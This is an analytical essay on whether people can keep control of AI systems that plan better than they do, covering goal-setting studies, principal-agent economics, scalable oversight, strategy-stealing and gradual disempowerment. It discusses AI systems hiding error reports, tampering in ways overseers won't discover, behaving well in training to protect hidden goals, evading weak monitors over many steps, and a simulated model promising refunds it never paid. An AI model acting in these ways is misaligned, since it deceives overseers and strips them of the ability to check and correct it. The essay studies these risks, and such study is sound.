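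Language models write much better goals than people do, at least in form. In *Optimized but Unowned*, Chi, Rietsche and colleagues (2026) recruited 470 American adults early in the year, leaving out anyone who had already made New Year's resolutions. Everyone wrote at least 100 words about the past year. A randomly chosen half then wrote three goals of their own. For the others, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote three goals based on what they had written, and they typed these out word for word so that both groups did some typing.

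| | Own goals | Model's goals |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of form (out of 5) | 3.70 | 4.69 |
| Feels like my own goal (out of 7) | 6.22 | 4.19 |
| Reflects what I truly want (out of 7) | 6.30 | 4.92 |
| Acted on at least two goals within two weeks | 72.8% | 46.6% |

The first row shows how well goals met five criteria: specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and tied to a date. An AI model scored the goals, and human raters who checked a sample agreed that the AI-written goals were better formed. The last row comes from the 332 people who answered a second survey two weeks later. The loss of ownership was larger among people with little confidence in their abilities, who may be the most likely to ask an AI for help.

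Chi and colleagues conclude that people were less motivated because the goals did not feel like theirs. The feeling of ownership statistically accounted for about a third of the difference in action. But the model's goals may also have been worse. The model's only information was what each person had written in a few minutes, and a goal can be specific and measurable without being worth pursuing. People who wrote their own goals could also choose things they already meant to do, which they would more easily have acted on two weeks later. The experiment shows that the model phrased goals better, but it doesn't show whether people chose better goals or merely liked their own choices more.

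Unlike most people who ask a chatbot for help, participants could not change the model's goals. Chi and colleagues recommend that people write the first draft and let the AI suggest improvements, but they did not test this. They also relied on participants' own reports of what they had done, and counted even one small step as acting on a goal.

People tend not to follow through on goals that don't feel like their own, which gives them some protection from plans that suit them badly. They lose this protection when AI agents do the work, because an agent will book the courses, send the applications and cancel the holiday as thoroughly for a goal the person only half wants as for any other.

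### An adviser who drafts every option

Some people already let an AI system do much of this deciding. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for exchanges that might lead someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act against their values. In some cases Claude wrote an entire personal message and the user seemed to send it unchanged. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases, but these were more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters. The researchers could identify the risk of harm in a conversation but usually could not see what happened afterwards. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more highly, so their satisfaction is a poor sign that they are still choosing for themselves.

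A mayor might have an AI adviser that drafts three options for every decision and recommends one. She keeps her formal authority because she signs every order, but she may no longer do much of the choosing. Her office could test this by having the adviser recommend an option at random when it rates all three about equally good. If the recommendation had no effect, she would pick that option about 33 times in 100. If she picks it 80 times, she is probably following the recommendation in about 70 cases and choosing freely in the other 30, about 10 of which match the recommendation by chance.

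This doesn't test whether the list leaves out something she would have preferred. To test that, she would have to write her own option before seeing the adviser's. People like goals better when they wrote them, so someone should rewrite all four options in the same style and let her choose a few weeks later, when she may no longer recognise hers. If she hardly ever picks her own, the adviser is better at turning her wishes into plans. She would then be much like the couple with the architect, and could reasonably keep using the adviser.

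It would be more worrying if her own options gradually became indistinguishable from the adviser's. She might have learned from it, as she would from a good colleague, or she might no longer be able to imagine anything it wouldn't suggest. Her past choices couldn't show which had happened, because for years she has chosen only from its lists. She would need something from outside to compare her options with, such as the plans she wrote before she had an adviser, a second adviser from a different company, or residents who want things that neither she nor the adviser has thought of.

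## Directing a system that plans better than you do

A mayor can at least read the three options that her AI adviser drafts. She is in a weaker position if it proposes a ten-year plan for drawing industry away from rival cities, because nobody can tell whether such a plan is good until most of it has happened. Strategy here means choosing a course of action over a long period when others will respond to it. If machines become much better at strategy than people, someone could choose the goal and control the off switch and still not understand what she was approving.

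Barak and Edelman argued in 2022 that machines would have little advantage in running companies and countries, where they expected people to matter more than in chess.

### People with tools against machines with plans

The two computer scientists assume that some future system will far outperform people in many fields, and they accept for the sake of argument that someone could build one that plans over years. They doubt only that such a system would beat people who have AI of their own.

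They sort AI systems by their goals. A short-term goal leads to a product that people can judge on its own merits, such as a bridge design, a piece of software or a choice of shares for the coming week. A long-term goal, such as maximising a company's value over a decade, needs a strategy that nobody can confidently assess before it is carried out. Taking over the world is also a long-term goal. A system that drives a car or trades shares still counts as short-term, so the category covers much more than tools that only give advice.

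On their account, people lose control to AI only if two hypotheses are both true:

1. There will be a powerful AI system with long-term goals.
2. In several important fields, *only* systems with long-term goals will be powerful.

The argument depends mainly on the second claim. If it is false, a company or country could use only short-term systems without falling behind. A hostile long-term planner would then face people whose engineers, analysts and security experts were as good as its own.

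Barak and Edelman illustrate this with two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and explains how it would improve something the managers can measure. It might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the managers could check whether their share rose. An AI chief executive follows a strategy that it cannot explain briefly. Similarly, a chess program may sacrifice its queen because it has a reply to every possible response, and the only full justification is an enormous tree of moves. The directors would have to trust the AI chief executive blindly, and keep trusting it to get the benefits. Barak and Edelman think sensible boards would refuse, and they see little evidence that strategies this intricate work outside games.

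Most real plans fall somewhere between the two. The managers may check market share, the number the adviser chose to show them, and find that it rose as promised. But the same plan may also have made the company dependent on one supplier, which matters only five years later.

### How soon foresight runs out

The main reason for doubting the second hypothesis is that the world is hard to predict. Superior forecasting helps a great deal over days or weeks, less over years, and hardly at all once chance dominates. Weather is the standard example. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast is worthless once the error reaches a certain size:

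useful days = 2 × log₂(worthless error ÷ starting error)

A forecaster whose starting error is a thousandth of the error that makes a forecast worthless can predict usefully about 20 days ahead. Measurements a thousand times more accurate extend that to about 40 days, and each further thousandfold improvement adds only 20 more. If business and politics behave like this, even a very capable planner cannot predict far ahead.

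This part of the argument seems right about prediction, but a strategist can do well without predicting much. Money, computers and allies are useful in almost any future, so a system can collect them without knowing what will happen. Small advantages also add up. If a company makes slightly better decisions than its rival and so grows 1 per cent a week faster, it will be about 13 times as large after five years, even if neither ever looks more than a week ahead. Barak and Edelman can answer that people with short-term AI would make those weekly decisions equally well, but that is true only if the people don't slow the decisions down or make them worse.

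A commenter on the essay pressed this point with the example of Amazon. Its chief executive could read perhaps 1,000 pages of reports a day, all of them summaries by other people. By the commenter's rough estimate, an AI chief executive could take in more than ten million times as much, down to the behaviour of individual customers. If the extra information is useful, a human chief executive either misses out on it or has short-term systems digest it for her, and those systems then make most of the decisions. The woman who gets one line of text from each of her 30,000 agents has the same problem.

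Barak and Edelman's other evidence comes from Sweden, where Dal Bó and colleagues compared the scores that men in various occupations had got on the army's entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average score, in standard deviations above the mean | Yearly earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640 |
| Economists | 1.0 | 530 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926 |
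| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675 |

Heads of large companies earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower, at about the 80th percentile compared with the doctors' 88th. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent.

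That doesn't follow, because companies also select for charisma, experience and luck, and people who have all of these are rarely the very cleverest too. Suppose large companies hire the best one in a thousand at the job. Those people are on average about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean in performance. If test scores have a correlation of *r* with performance, and the relationship is a straight line, then:

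average test score of those hired = 3.4 × *r*

An average of 0.85 makes *r* about 0.25. Cleverness would then be a fairly small part of the job, but each extra bit would help as much as the last. The table also shows that heads of bigger companies score higher. There are no data far beyond the human range, so we can't infer from this what happens there.

Edelman largely accepted this criticism. In his LessWrong comments, collected in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, he agreed that the point about chief executives "might be the weakest in the article". He said he was uncertain in large part because good evidence on intelligence and long-term planning is very hard to find. He also argued that even if smarter chief executives do better, short-term AI might give ordinary ones the same advantage.

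### What machines have learned to do since 2022

Barak and Edelman wrote before ChatGPT, so later systems provide a real test of their premises.

METR estimates the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. This was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March 2026. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. By recent estimates, the length doubles about every four months. If that trend continued, seven more doublings from 16 hours would bring it to about 2,000 hours, or one working year, around the middle of 2028.

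METR and Epoch AI have also built MirrorCode, a test in which models must rebuild complex existing software on their own. In *Import AI 453*, Clark (2026) reported that models could do this for programs with thousands of lines of code, which he thought would surprise most people. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he has a stake in the subject.

These are long tasks, but by Barak and Edelman's definition they are not long-term goals. A person can compare the rebuilt program with the original, and no competitor is trying to make it fail. The results therefore support their prediction that AI would make an excellent engineer, but they are little evidence of whether it would make an excellent strategist.

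One of their technical premises has held up less well. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and gets a reward for good results. Barak and Edelman pointed out that rewards become very rare if a task has many steps and any step can lead to a dead end. With a chance *p* of a dead end at each of *H* steps:

chance of reaching the reward = (1 − *p*)^*H*

If *p*, the chance of failing at each step, is 1 per cent, a task of 100 steps succeeds 37 per cent of the time, but a task of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. The system would have almost no successes to learn from. However, models already trained on huge amounts of text make fewer mistakes to begin with. If *p* falls to 0.1 per cent, they finish 1,000 steps 37 per cent of the time, which gives them plenty of successes to learn from. Since 2024, AI companies have made reinforcement learning a central part of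 training, mostly on problems with checkable answers such as mathematics and programming. The difficulty that Barak and Edelman identified remains for goals that take years, because nobody can repeat the attempt enough times for a system to learn from the results.

They also expected most of a system's abilities to come from training on short-term objectives rather than from experience on the job. They compared a worker who reads or hears about 2 million tokens (short pieces of text) a year with a system trained on a trillion tokens, which they equated with 5 million years of work. The correct figure at that rate is 500,000 years, which is still far longer than any person's career.

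Forecasting is closer to strategy. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores predictions by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect score is 0, and always saying 50 per cent earns 0.25. In October 2025 the best human forecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101, and the institute projected from the trend that models would catch up around the end of 2026. A system from the company Mantic had already come eighth among more than 500 entrants in a 2025 tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. Most of these questions resolve within months. If Barak and Edelman are right, the machines' eventual lead should be smaller on questions about the more distant future, but testing that will take years.

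Researchers use simulated businesses to test whether a model can stick to a plan. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson of Andon Labs had models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock and setting prices, with $500 to start. The best model finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried it. But every model failed in some runs, for instance because it misread a delivery date and never recovered. In a harder version that lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about $8,000 in early 2026, well short of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimated a good strategy could earn. The model also promised customers refunds that it didn't pay.

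The newsletter *AI 157: Burn the Boats* describes wargames in which models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic played against each other in simulated crises. The models used at least tactical nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time, had accidents in the fog of war 86 per cent of the time, and never surrendered. Human experts in similar simulations were much less aggressive, which suggests that the models were more willing to escalate but not that they planned better. A general who consulted such a system might get poor strategic advice that confidently favours escalation.

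### Persuasion and the second hypothesis

Barak and Edelman doubted that superior intelligence would bring great powers of social manipulation. They observed that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy knows how little intelligence helps. One commenter replied that people are much better than other dogs at getting a bone from a dog, because they know how to distract it or offer it something it wants more.

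Experiments now support the commenter. In *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The work is a preprint, and persuading someone to give to charity is far easier than manipulating a government for years. Still, the results make it hard to argue that intelligence gives machines little advantage when they talk to people.

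The finding weakens the argument. Barak and Edelman favour an arrangement in which a person listens to an AI adviser and then decides. If the adviser is more persuasive than any human colleague, the person's final decision is a weaker safeguard than Barak and Edelman assumed. People could still use such systems against a hostile planner, because persuading someone in a single conversation is a short-term task.

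Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, gave the most detailed reply when Barak and Edelman posted the essay on LessWrong. He agreed that AI systems would probably be relatively better at short, well-defined tasks, and that sticking to such tasks could postpone serious trouble. But he thought the systems could develop long-term goals even if nobody wanted them to.

Suppose a company trains an AI system to write code and rewards it when the code performs well in its first hour of use. The system may learn to hide error reports. When the company finds out weeks later, it trains the system not to do that. The system may then learn not to tamper with reports, or it may learn not to tamper in any way that the company will discover later. In the second case, the system has acquired a goal that depends on what happens weeks ahead, although the company only wanted good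 code. Christiano made a wild guess that there was a 40 per cent chance of significant trouble of this kind. He also put the chance of a second possibility at about 25 per cent: a system with some unrelated long-term goal would behave well in training so that training would not change that goal.

Edelman answered that companies would notice such failures and be harmed by them, as they are by dishonest employees, whereas the harm polluters cause through climate change falls on others. Events have partly supported him. OpenAI shelved a model that did not stay within its authority, but only after earlier agents had attacked an outside company. Edelman also conceded that another of the essay's suggestions, extracting a safe short-term system from a long-term one, would probably be extremely hard.

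Another commenter offered to bet on whether AI systems would run mostly on their own for long periods by 2026. Barak replied that such a system would consist of pieces that each made progress people could understand, just as a self-driving car crosses America by getting from one point to the next. He has since joined OpenAI. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that capabilities are still improving exponentially and that alignment is improving too, but not enough to match the higher stakes. Neither author seems to have withdrawn the essay's main argument.

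The second hypothesis remains unproven. People get most of the value of AI from systems that write code, answer questions and analyse data, and no company has fallen behind because it lacked an AI that could plan ten years ahead. But systems for short tasks are harder to separate from systems for long-term planning than Barak and Edelman hoped, since the same model can write a single function or manage a project for days.

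### Owners, managers and machines

People already direct others who know more than they do. Shareholders own companies they couldn't run, and patients hire surgeons. Economists call the person who wants something done the principal and the person who acts for her the agent, and they distinguish two reasons the agent may serve her badly.

- *Hidden information.* The agent knows something relevant that the principal doesn't. A factory manager may know that the plant could produce a fifth more, and keep quiet so that the owner sets an easy target.
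- *Hidden action.* The principal can't see what the agent does. The owner sees the year's profits but not whether the manager worked hard or was merely lucky.

A common remedy for hidden action is to pay for results. Suppose hard work costs the manager the equivalent of $10,000 and raises the chance of a successful year from 50 to 70 per cent. A bonus makes hard work worthwhile only if:

bonus × (0.70 − 0.50) ≥ $10,000

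So the bonus must be at least $50,000. The hard-working manager will receive it 70 per cent of the time, or $35,000 on average, for effort that costs him $10,000. Economists call the extra $25,000 an agency rent, the amount the agent gains because the principal can't observe him directly.

The rent grows when results are weaker evidence of effort. If hard work raises the chance of success only from 50 to 55 per cent, the bonus must be $200,000 and the rent is $100,000. Long-term strategies have this problem because so much luck comes between the decision and the result.

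Owners have other remedies. A manager who cheats may never find another job, and a court may fine or imprison him. Auditors can inspect the books and usually understand what they find, because they are about as capable as the manager.

It is unclear how many of these methods would work on an AI system. A bonus motivates only an agent that wants something the principal can give or withhold. Courts can punish the company that runs a system, but the threat of prison would not deter the system itself. Reputation might work better than expected, because all copies of a model share a record and a company could withdraw every copy after catching one misbehaving. But that threat deters only a system that aims to stay in use, and such a system would also have a reason to hide its mistakes.

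Owners of AI systems also have powers that no employer has. They can record everything a system writes, run it through the same situation a thousand times, and retrain it if they dislike the result. These powers are useful as long as the system doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test.

Christiano's *What Failure Looks Like* describes a future in which AI systems pursue measurable goals ever more effectively while people gradually lose the ability to steer. In 2019 the economist Robin Hanson criticised this account in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, arguing that this would be a principal-agent problem with extraordinarily high rents. He said economists had studied such problems for decades and had not found that they become catastrophic when agents are cleverer than their principals.

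Carlier and Davidson (2020) examined his claim in *What Can the Principal-Agent Literature Tell Us About AI Risk?* and concluded that the research doesn't transfer easily to AI. Economists' models usually give the agent one narrow advantage, such as knowing how hard he worked. They rarely deal with a principal who can't imagine some of the agent's options, and they tend to assume that someone will enforce the contract. The absence of catastrophes in these models is therefore weak evidence that AI won't cause any, though it isn't evidence that AI will.

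Christiano's scenario also doesn't require people to become poorer. Suppose AI agents manage everyone's wealth, which grows by 5 per cent a year, and each year they divert 1 per cent of what people own to themselves and invest it equally well. The human share after *n* years is:

human share = 0.99^*n*

After 70 years people would own just under half of everything. They would be about 15 times as rich as when they started, so they might see no reason to complain. People can therefore lose control by paying a modest rent if the agents who receive it accumulate it and have aims of their own.

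### Checking what you could not have invented

People may be able to audit a more capable agent, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone looking for two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 might try every prime number in turn and succeed on the twenty-third, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. Barak and Edelman likewise point out that quantum mechanics took thousands of years to discover, yet undergraduates can learn it with brains no better than those of the ancient Greeks. Even a very complicated system might therefore be able to explain its reasoning to a much simpler checker.

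Plans are harder to check than products. The owner of an AI programmer can read its code and ask for reasons, or run the code and see what happens. Reading is safer but limits her to code she can understand. Running the code removes that limit, but it rewards anything that produces good-looking results. Christiano describes a similar choice in which a machine proposes a particle accelerator design and supports it with physics that nobody can follow. People can approve the design and hope, or reject it and permanently give up whatever such designs could achieve.

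Running a long-term strategy may be the only real way to test it, and the owner can learn very little from one result. To have a good chance of distinguishing a strategist whose plans succeed 60 per cent of the time from one whose plans succeed half the time, she would need to see about 150 finished plans. If each takes ten years, she will never see that many. She could require the strategist to show that each step improves something she can measure, as Barak and Edelman's AI adviser would have to, but a strategist can do that and still be preparing something else.

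Checking is also much harder when the other side is trying to hide something. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, measured this in four games between AI models of different strength, in which the weaker model had to supervise the stronger. They then calculated how often supervision would succeed with a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, even if the overseers worked through a chain of intermediate models, each checking the next:

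| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding a hidden opponent through conversation) | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| Wargame | 9.4% |

In chess, a 400-point gap gives the weaker player about 9 per cent of the points, and in three of the games the overseer did little better. The overseer's odds get worse as the gap widens. The games are artificial and no people took part, so the exact figures wouldn't apply to a real company. But the results are a reason not to assume that a chain of AI supervisors can control a much stronger system.

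How much a 10 per cent chance is worth depends on how many times the system has to escape notice. If one hidden action is enough to put it beyond anyone's reach, it succeeds nine times in ten. If it needs 20 separate steps, and the overseer has an independent 10 per cent chance of noticing each, it gets through all of them only 12 per cent of the time:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

People can make weak oversight more effective by ensuring that no single action is decisive, for example by requiring separate approval to move money, copy the system or change its permissions. The steps would have to be independent, because overseers who miss a problem in one may miss problems in all the others for the same reason.

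Debate did best in the table, and other experiments with it are encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two AI models argued for opposite answers to questions about a story that the judge hadn't read. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without the debate. The judges also became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several versions of an argument and using the most convincing one. Persuasion seems much less dangerous when an equally able opponent can quote a passage that contradicts a false claim. But debaters would have no such passage to quote about the outcome of a ten-year plan, because the events haven't happened yet.

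Help from AI also depends on the aims of the systems that provide it. Barak and Edelman hoped that short-term systems would strengthen computer security and monitor other AI. Christiano agreed that this could at least delay trouble, but he warned that if the most capable systems all had aims that conflicted with people's, the defenders might side with the attackers. Similarly, two debaters could both gain by hiding the same fact from the judge.

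### Copying the other side's strategy

People might not need to understand a superior strategy if their own AI could carry out an equally good one for them. Christiano (writing as paulfchristiano, 2019) explored this idea in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, assuming that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one whose aims conflict with people's) could use to influence the distant future, people with similar resources could use an equivalent one to gain as much flexible influence. Flexible influence here means things such as wealth or computing power, which are useful for almost any purpose.

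If he is right, people with aligned AI systems and 99 per cent of the world's resources at the start would end up with about 99 per cent of the influence over the world's future. They would need to solve alignment and start with most of the resources, but they wouldn't have to be better strategists than the machines.

The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the player who goes second can't have a strategy that always wins. If there were one, the first player could make any opening move, then pretend to be second and use the same strategy. Both players would win, which is impossible. The proof works because both players have the same moves and an extra mark never hurts. The real world has many players, and they don't all have the same moves, so Christiano's assumption is at best approximately true.

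He discusses many ways it could fail. One is that aligning an AI system may make it less effective, for instance because it has to wait for people to approve its decisions. How much this matters depends on the size of the handicap. Suppose unaligned systems increase their resources by 10 per cent a year and aligned ones by 9 per cent. People who start with 99 per cent of all resources would still have about 98 per cent after 50 years. If the aligned systems grow by only 5 per cent a year, the two sides would have equal resources after about 99 years.

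Other failures are unrelated to growth. People need food and air, so an unaligned AI could threaten them with a pandemic or a famine that would hardly affect it, and they couldn't make an equivalent threat. People also quarrel and obey laws, while many copies of one AI might act together without hesitation. And an AI that is good at persuasion can influence its opponents' voters and leaders, who have no comparable way to influence it.

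People may also fail to use their share well. Someone who cares more about the next ten years than the next thousand will spend resources that an unaligned AI would save. In the post's discussion, Christiano suggested that this would give the AI only a one-time advantage. Wei Dai, another contributor to the forum, replied that people could still lose much of the future's potential value this way, if they would care more about the long term after thinking it over. Christiano was particularly concerned that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

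Wei Dai's deepest objection was that an AI that respects its user's wishes must follow them even when she is mistaken. She won't ask for a strategy too subtle for her to understand, and an AI that does only what she would ask for will lose to one that has no user to satisfy. Corrigibility, which lets her correct the AI, could therefore also make it uncompetitive.

Christiano answered that she wouldn't have to choose the strategy. Instead of telling the AI to start a car company, she could tell it to make money and ensure that she stays in control of the company and its profits. The AI could then use any strategy that met those goals, including ones she didn't understand. But he acknowledged that she might not be able to tell whether she was in control. The AI would have to work out what she would count as being in control if she understood the situation and had thought about it carefully.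 If it got this wrong, she might watch her company grow and keep signing its accounts long after she had lost the power to change what it did.

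## What competition does to human decision-makers

Suppose the owner really controls her company, because she has merged with a loyal AI or given an AI goals that it faithfully pursues. She could still lose to a rival who has done neither, if making and checking decisions herself slows her company down.

### The price of waiting for people

Machines speed up only the work that people hand over. If people keep a share *h* of the work and machines do the rest *s* times faster, the whole job speeds up by:

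speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. Suppose a project used to take people 100 days. The owner keeps five days of decisions and checks, and machines that are 100 times faster do the other 95 days' work in 0.95 days. The project then takes 5.95 days, about 17 times faster than before. A rival who leaves everything to the same machines finishes in one day.

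The gap widens as the machines improve:

| Share left to people | Speed-up with machines 100 times faster | With machines 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17 | 20 |
| 1% | 50 | 91 |
| 0.5% | 67 | 167 |
| None | 100 | 1,000 |

If people keep 5 per cent of the work, the company can't get more than 20 times faster, however good its machines are. The owner therefore has a reason to cut the human share each time the machines improve, even if she never intends to remove people altogether.

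The formula describes how long one project takes. She could finish as many projects as her rival by hiring more reviewers and running projects side by side, but it would cost her more. Each project would still arrive about five days later, a delay that hardly matters for a bridge design but would be far too long for trading shares.

Her checks may also prevent expensive mistakes. Suppose that people catch every serious error, and that she completes 17 projects in the time her rival completes 100. Keeping people pays if:

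17 × value of a project > 100 × (value of a project − expected loss from errors)

The expected loss must therefore exceed 83 per cent of a project's value. If a project is worth $10,000 and one project in 1,000 contains a serious error, that error must cost more than $8.3 million.

That test is harsh because it assumes another project is always waiting. If customers want only ten projects a year, extra speed earns nothing, and people pay for themselves whenever they prevent losses greater than their wages. If checking costs $1,000 a project, an error costing more than $1 million is enough to justify the checks. But people who can't recognise the machine's errors prevent no losses, so keeping them never pays.

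A company also has little reason to prevent losses that fall on others. If it would bear only a tenth of the damage, an error has to do ten times as much damage before the company gains by preventing it.

Careless companies may end up ahead of careful ones even when carelessness is a bad bet for each company. Suppose ten companies work without people, and each project carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of an error that destroys the company. After 1,000 projects each, any given company has a 37 per cent chance of still existing, but the chance that at least one survives is about 99 per cent. A careful competitor would have completed only about 170 projects in the same time. Investors who looked at a survivor might conclude that checking was a waste of money.

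### Code that nobody reads

Software companies already face this choice. A programmer who wants to change a program submits a "pull request", which a colleague normally reviews before the change goes in. In June 2025, one company's technology chief told staff to use AI to double the number of these changes per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at that company.

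The company reached its target in ten months. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, and by the end the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as written by AI. The total volume grew by a factor of 3.1, partly because more people were contributing code, but the number of reviewers grew only by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer's load doubled.

People reviewed 89 per cent of changes at the start and 68 per cent at the end, while the share covered by AI reviewers rose from about 19 to about 84 per cent. For every 100 changes in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. People reviewed 89 of the 100 and about 211 of the 310, so they reviewed more changes than before, but the number that no person reviewed grew ninefold, from 11 to 99. Their reviews also became less thorough. The share of changes on which a person wrote a comment fell from about 39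 to 21 per cent, and people approved about half without comment.

The share of changes that programmers later reversed stayed flat, so the company may have been right that it could manage with less human review. But He and colleagues note that this measure misses many defects and is a poor guide to whether the code will be hard to maintain. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites less reassuring findings from Faros AI, a vendor, that teams using AI heavily had 9 per cent more bugs and spent 91 per cent more time on review.

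People seem to be paying less attention elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code for AI research and found that reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines than in early 2024, even on changes that showed no sign of AI use. Some companies have given up human review entirely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the instructions that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Other programmers insist that people must stay accountable for every change.

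Yampolskiy argues that capability and control are inversely related, so uncontrolled AI designs may outcompete aligned ones. The same reasoning applies to a person merged with AI if her brain becomes the slow part of the combined system, as niplav expected.

The speed-up formula supports this view where control means waiting for a person, but not where it means that a system follows instructions, because customers pay for systems that do. The company that He and colleagues studied removed much of its human review but presumably still wanted code that did what it asked for. The pressure there also came from an internal target, so the study shows what happens when someone rewards speed but only suggests how rivals would affect each other.

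### How people could lose control without a rebellion

If companies, governments and publishers all made the same trade, people could lose control of society while every machine did as its owner asked. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how this might happen:

1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well. People steer them deliberately, for instance by voting, but these systems also need people's work and cooperation.
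2. AI becomes better and cheaper at that work, so employers, officials and audiences choose it for sensible reasons of their own.
3. Those who run an institution that no longer needs people lose little by ignoring them.
4. People try to use one institution to correct another, but that one is also ceasing to need them.

Shops sell coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because their work is useful. Labour's share of American GDP has stayed at around 60 per cent for over a century. If AI did the work, that money would stop going mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to make what people want. A company whose board preferred a human chief executive might have to compete with companies run by AI.

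States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped bring about public education and wider political rights, and that even a dictator has to worry that his soldiers will refuse an order. They compare a state funded by AI profits to one funded by oil, which depends less on its citizens. If its police were also automated, the AI-funded state would have little to fear from protest. Elections could continue, but politicians might rely on AI to draft laws and even to understand existing ones.

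Culture has depended on people to pass it on, which has limited how harmful an idea can become. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write and spread ideas among themselves could keep such a belief going without any human believers.

The fourth step makes the process hard to reverse. Suppose people lose their wages and the government gives everyone an income from taxes on AI companies. This solves the immediate problem, but people now depend on a government that doesn't need them. They might be much richer than today and still have no way to make it meet their demands.

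Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, finds it implausible that people would gradually lose power without resisting. He objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include feedback that makes the decline worse but none that would slow it. Historically, people have organised against new technologies and changed how societies used them. He expects that the mere anticipation of very powerful AI could set off major social conflict, which might change the course of events.

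He is probably right that people would resist. Whether they succeed depends heavily on when they act, because a strike has little force once machines can do the strikers' jobs. Conflict could also push governments to hand more control to AI if they feared losing to an enemy that had already done so.

### When helping people would pay for the machines

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) presents a mathematical model of when competition among AI systems would favour those that help people. Successful systems attract money and attention, which lead to more copies. A helpful copy uses a fraction *c* of its resources to serve people, so it usually multiplies more slowly than a copy that uses all of its resources to replicate.

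Helpfulness can still survive because copies of the same system share their faults. Occasionally a failure strikes all of them at once, and they need repair. If people repair the helpful ones first, being helpful works like insurance. When people identify the helpful copies perfectly and give no other rewards, the share of helpful behaviour that competition favours is:

helpful share = p/c − (1 − p) × a

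Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each round of training and release, and *a* is how well the systems can repair themselves, as a fraction of how well people can repair them. If *p* is 2 per cent and *c* is 10 per cent, competition favours helpful behaviour 20 per cent of the time when the systems can't repair themselves. It favours no helpful behaviour once they can repair themselves about a fifth as well as people can.

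People also have to judge correctly which copies to repair. With the same numbers and no self-repair, helpfulness disappears unless they are right more than about 86 per cent of the time. Judging takes effort, and everyone benefits from helpful AI whether or not they made that effort, so people may leave it to others until nobody does it.

Even then, some helpfulness may not be enough for people to survive if the unhelpful behaviour does more harm. In one set of 1,000 simulations, Lo and Zhao gave the systems some capacity for self-repair and varied only when failures occurred. In 52 per cent of the runs, the systems became helpful enough for people to survive. By contrast, systems that depend entirely on people for repair can't wipe them out in the model, because as people decline, the systems lose the help they need to recover.

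Lo and Zhao present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. They also assume that unhelpful behaviour harms people, and leave out much of how companies and governments choose which systems to develop. But their model makes Kulveit and colleagues' worry more precise. In the model, people have the most influence over AI while it still needs them, and they have to use that influence selectively.

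### The case that AI is a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to remain necessary. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare current and future AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people stayed in charge.

Narayanan and Kapoor begin by distinguishing between inventing a technology and using it. A laboratory may improve its models every few months, but other companies must then turn the models into products, and buyers must reorganise their work around those products. Factory owners took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors, because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations in those fields have to test carefully and answer to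 regulators.

They also doubt that companies gain by giving up control, because a system that makes costly mistakes is a bad product. They point to self-driving cars, where a good safety record has helped companies succeed. They expect a growing share of jobs to consist of specifying what AI should do and supervising it, much as the Industrial Revolution turned many manual workers into machine operators. Supervisors would not have to read everything, because they could use audits, automatic monitoring and limits on what each system may access.

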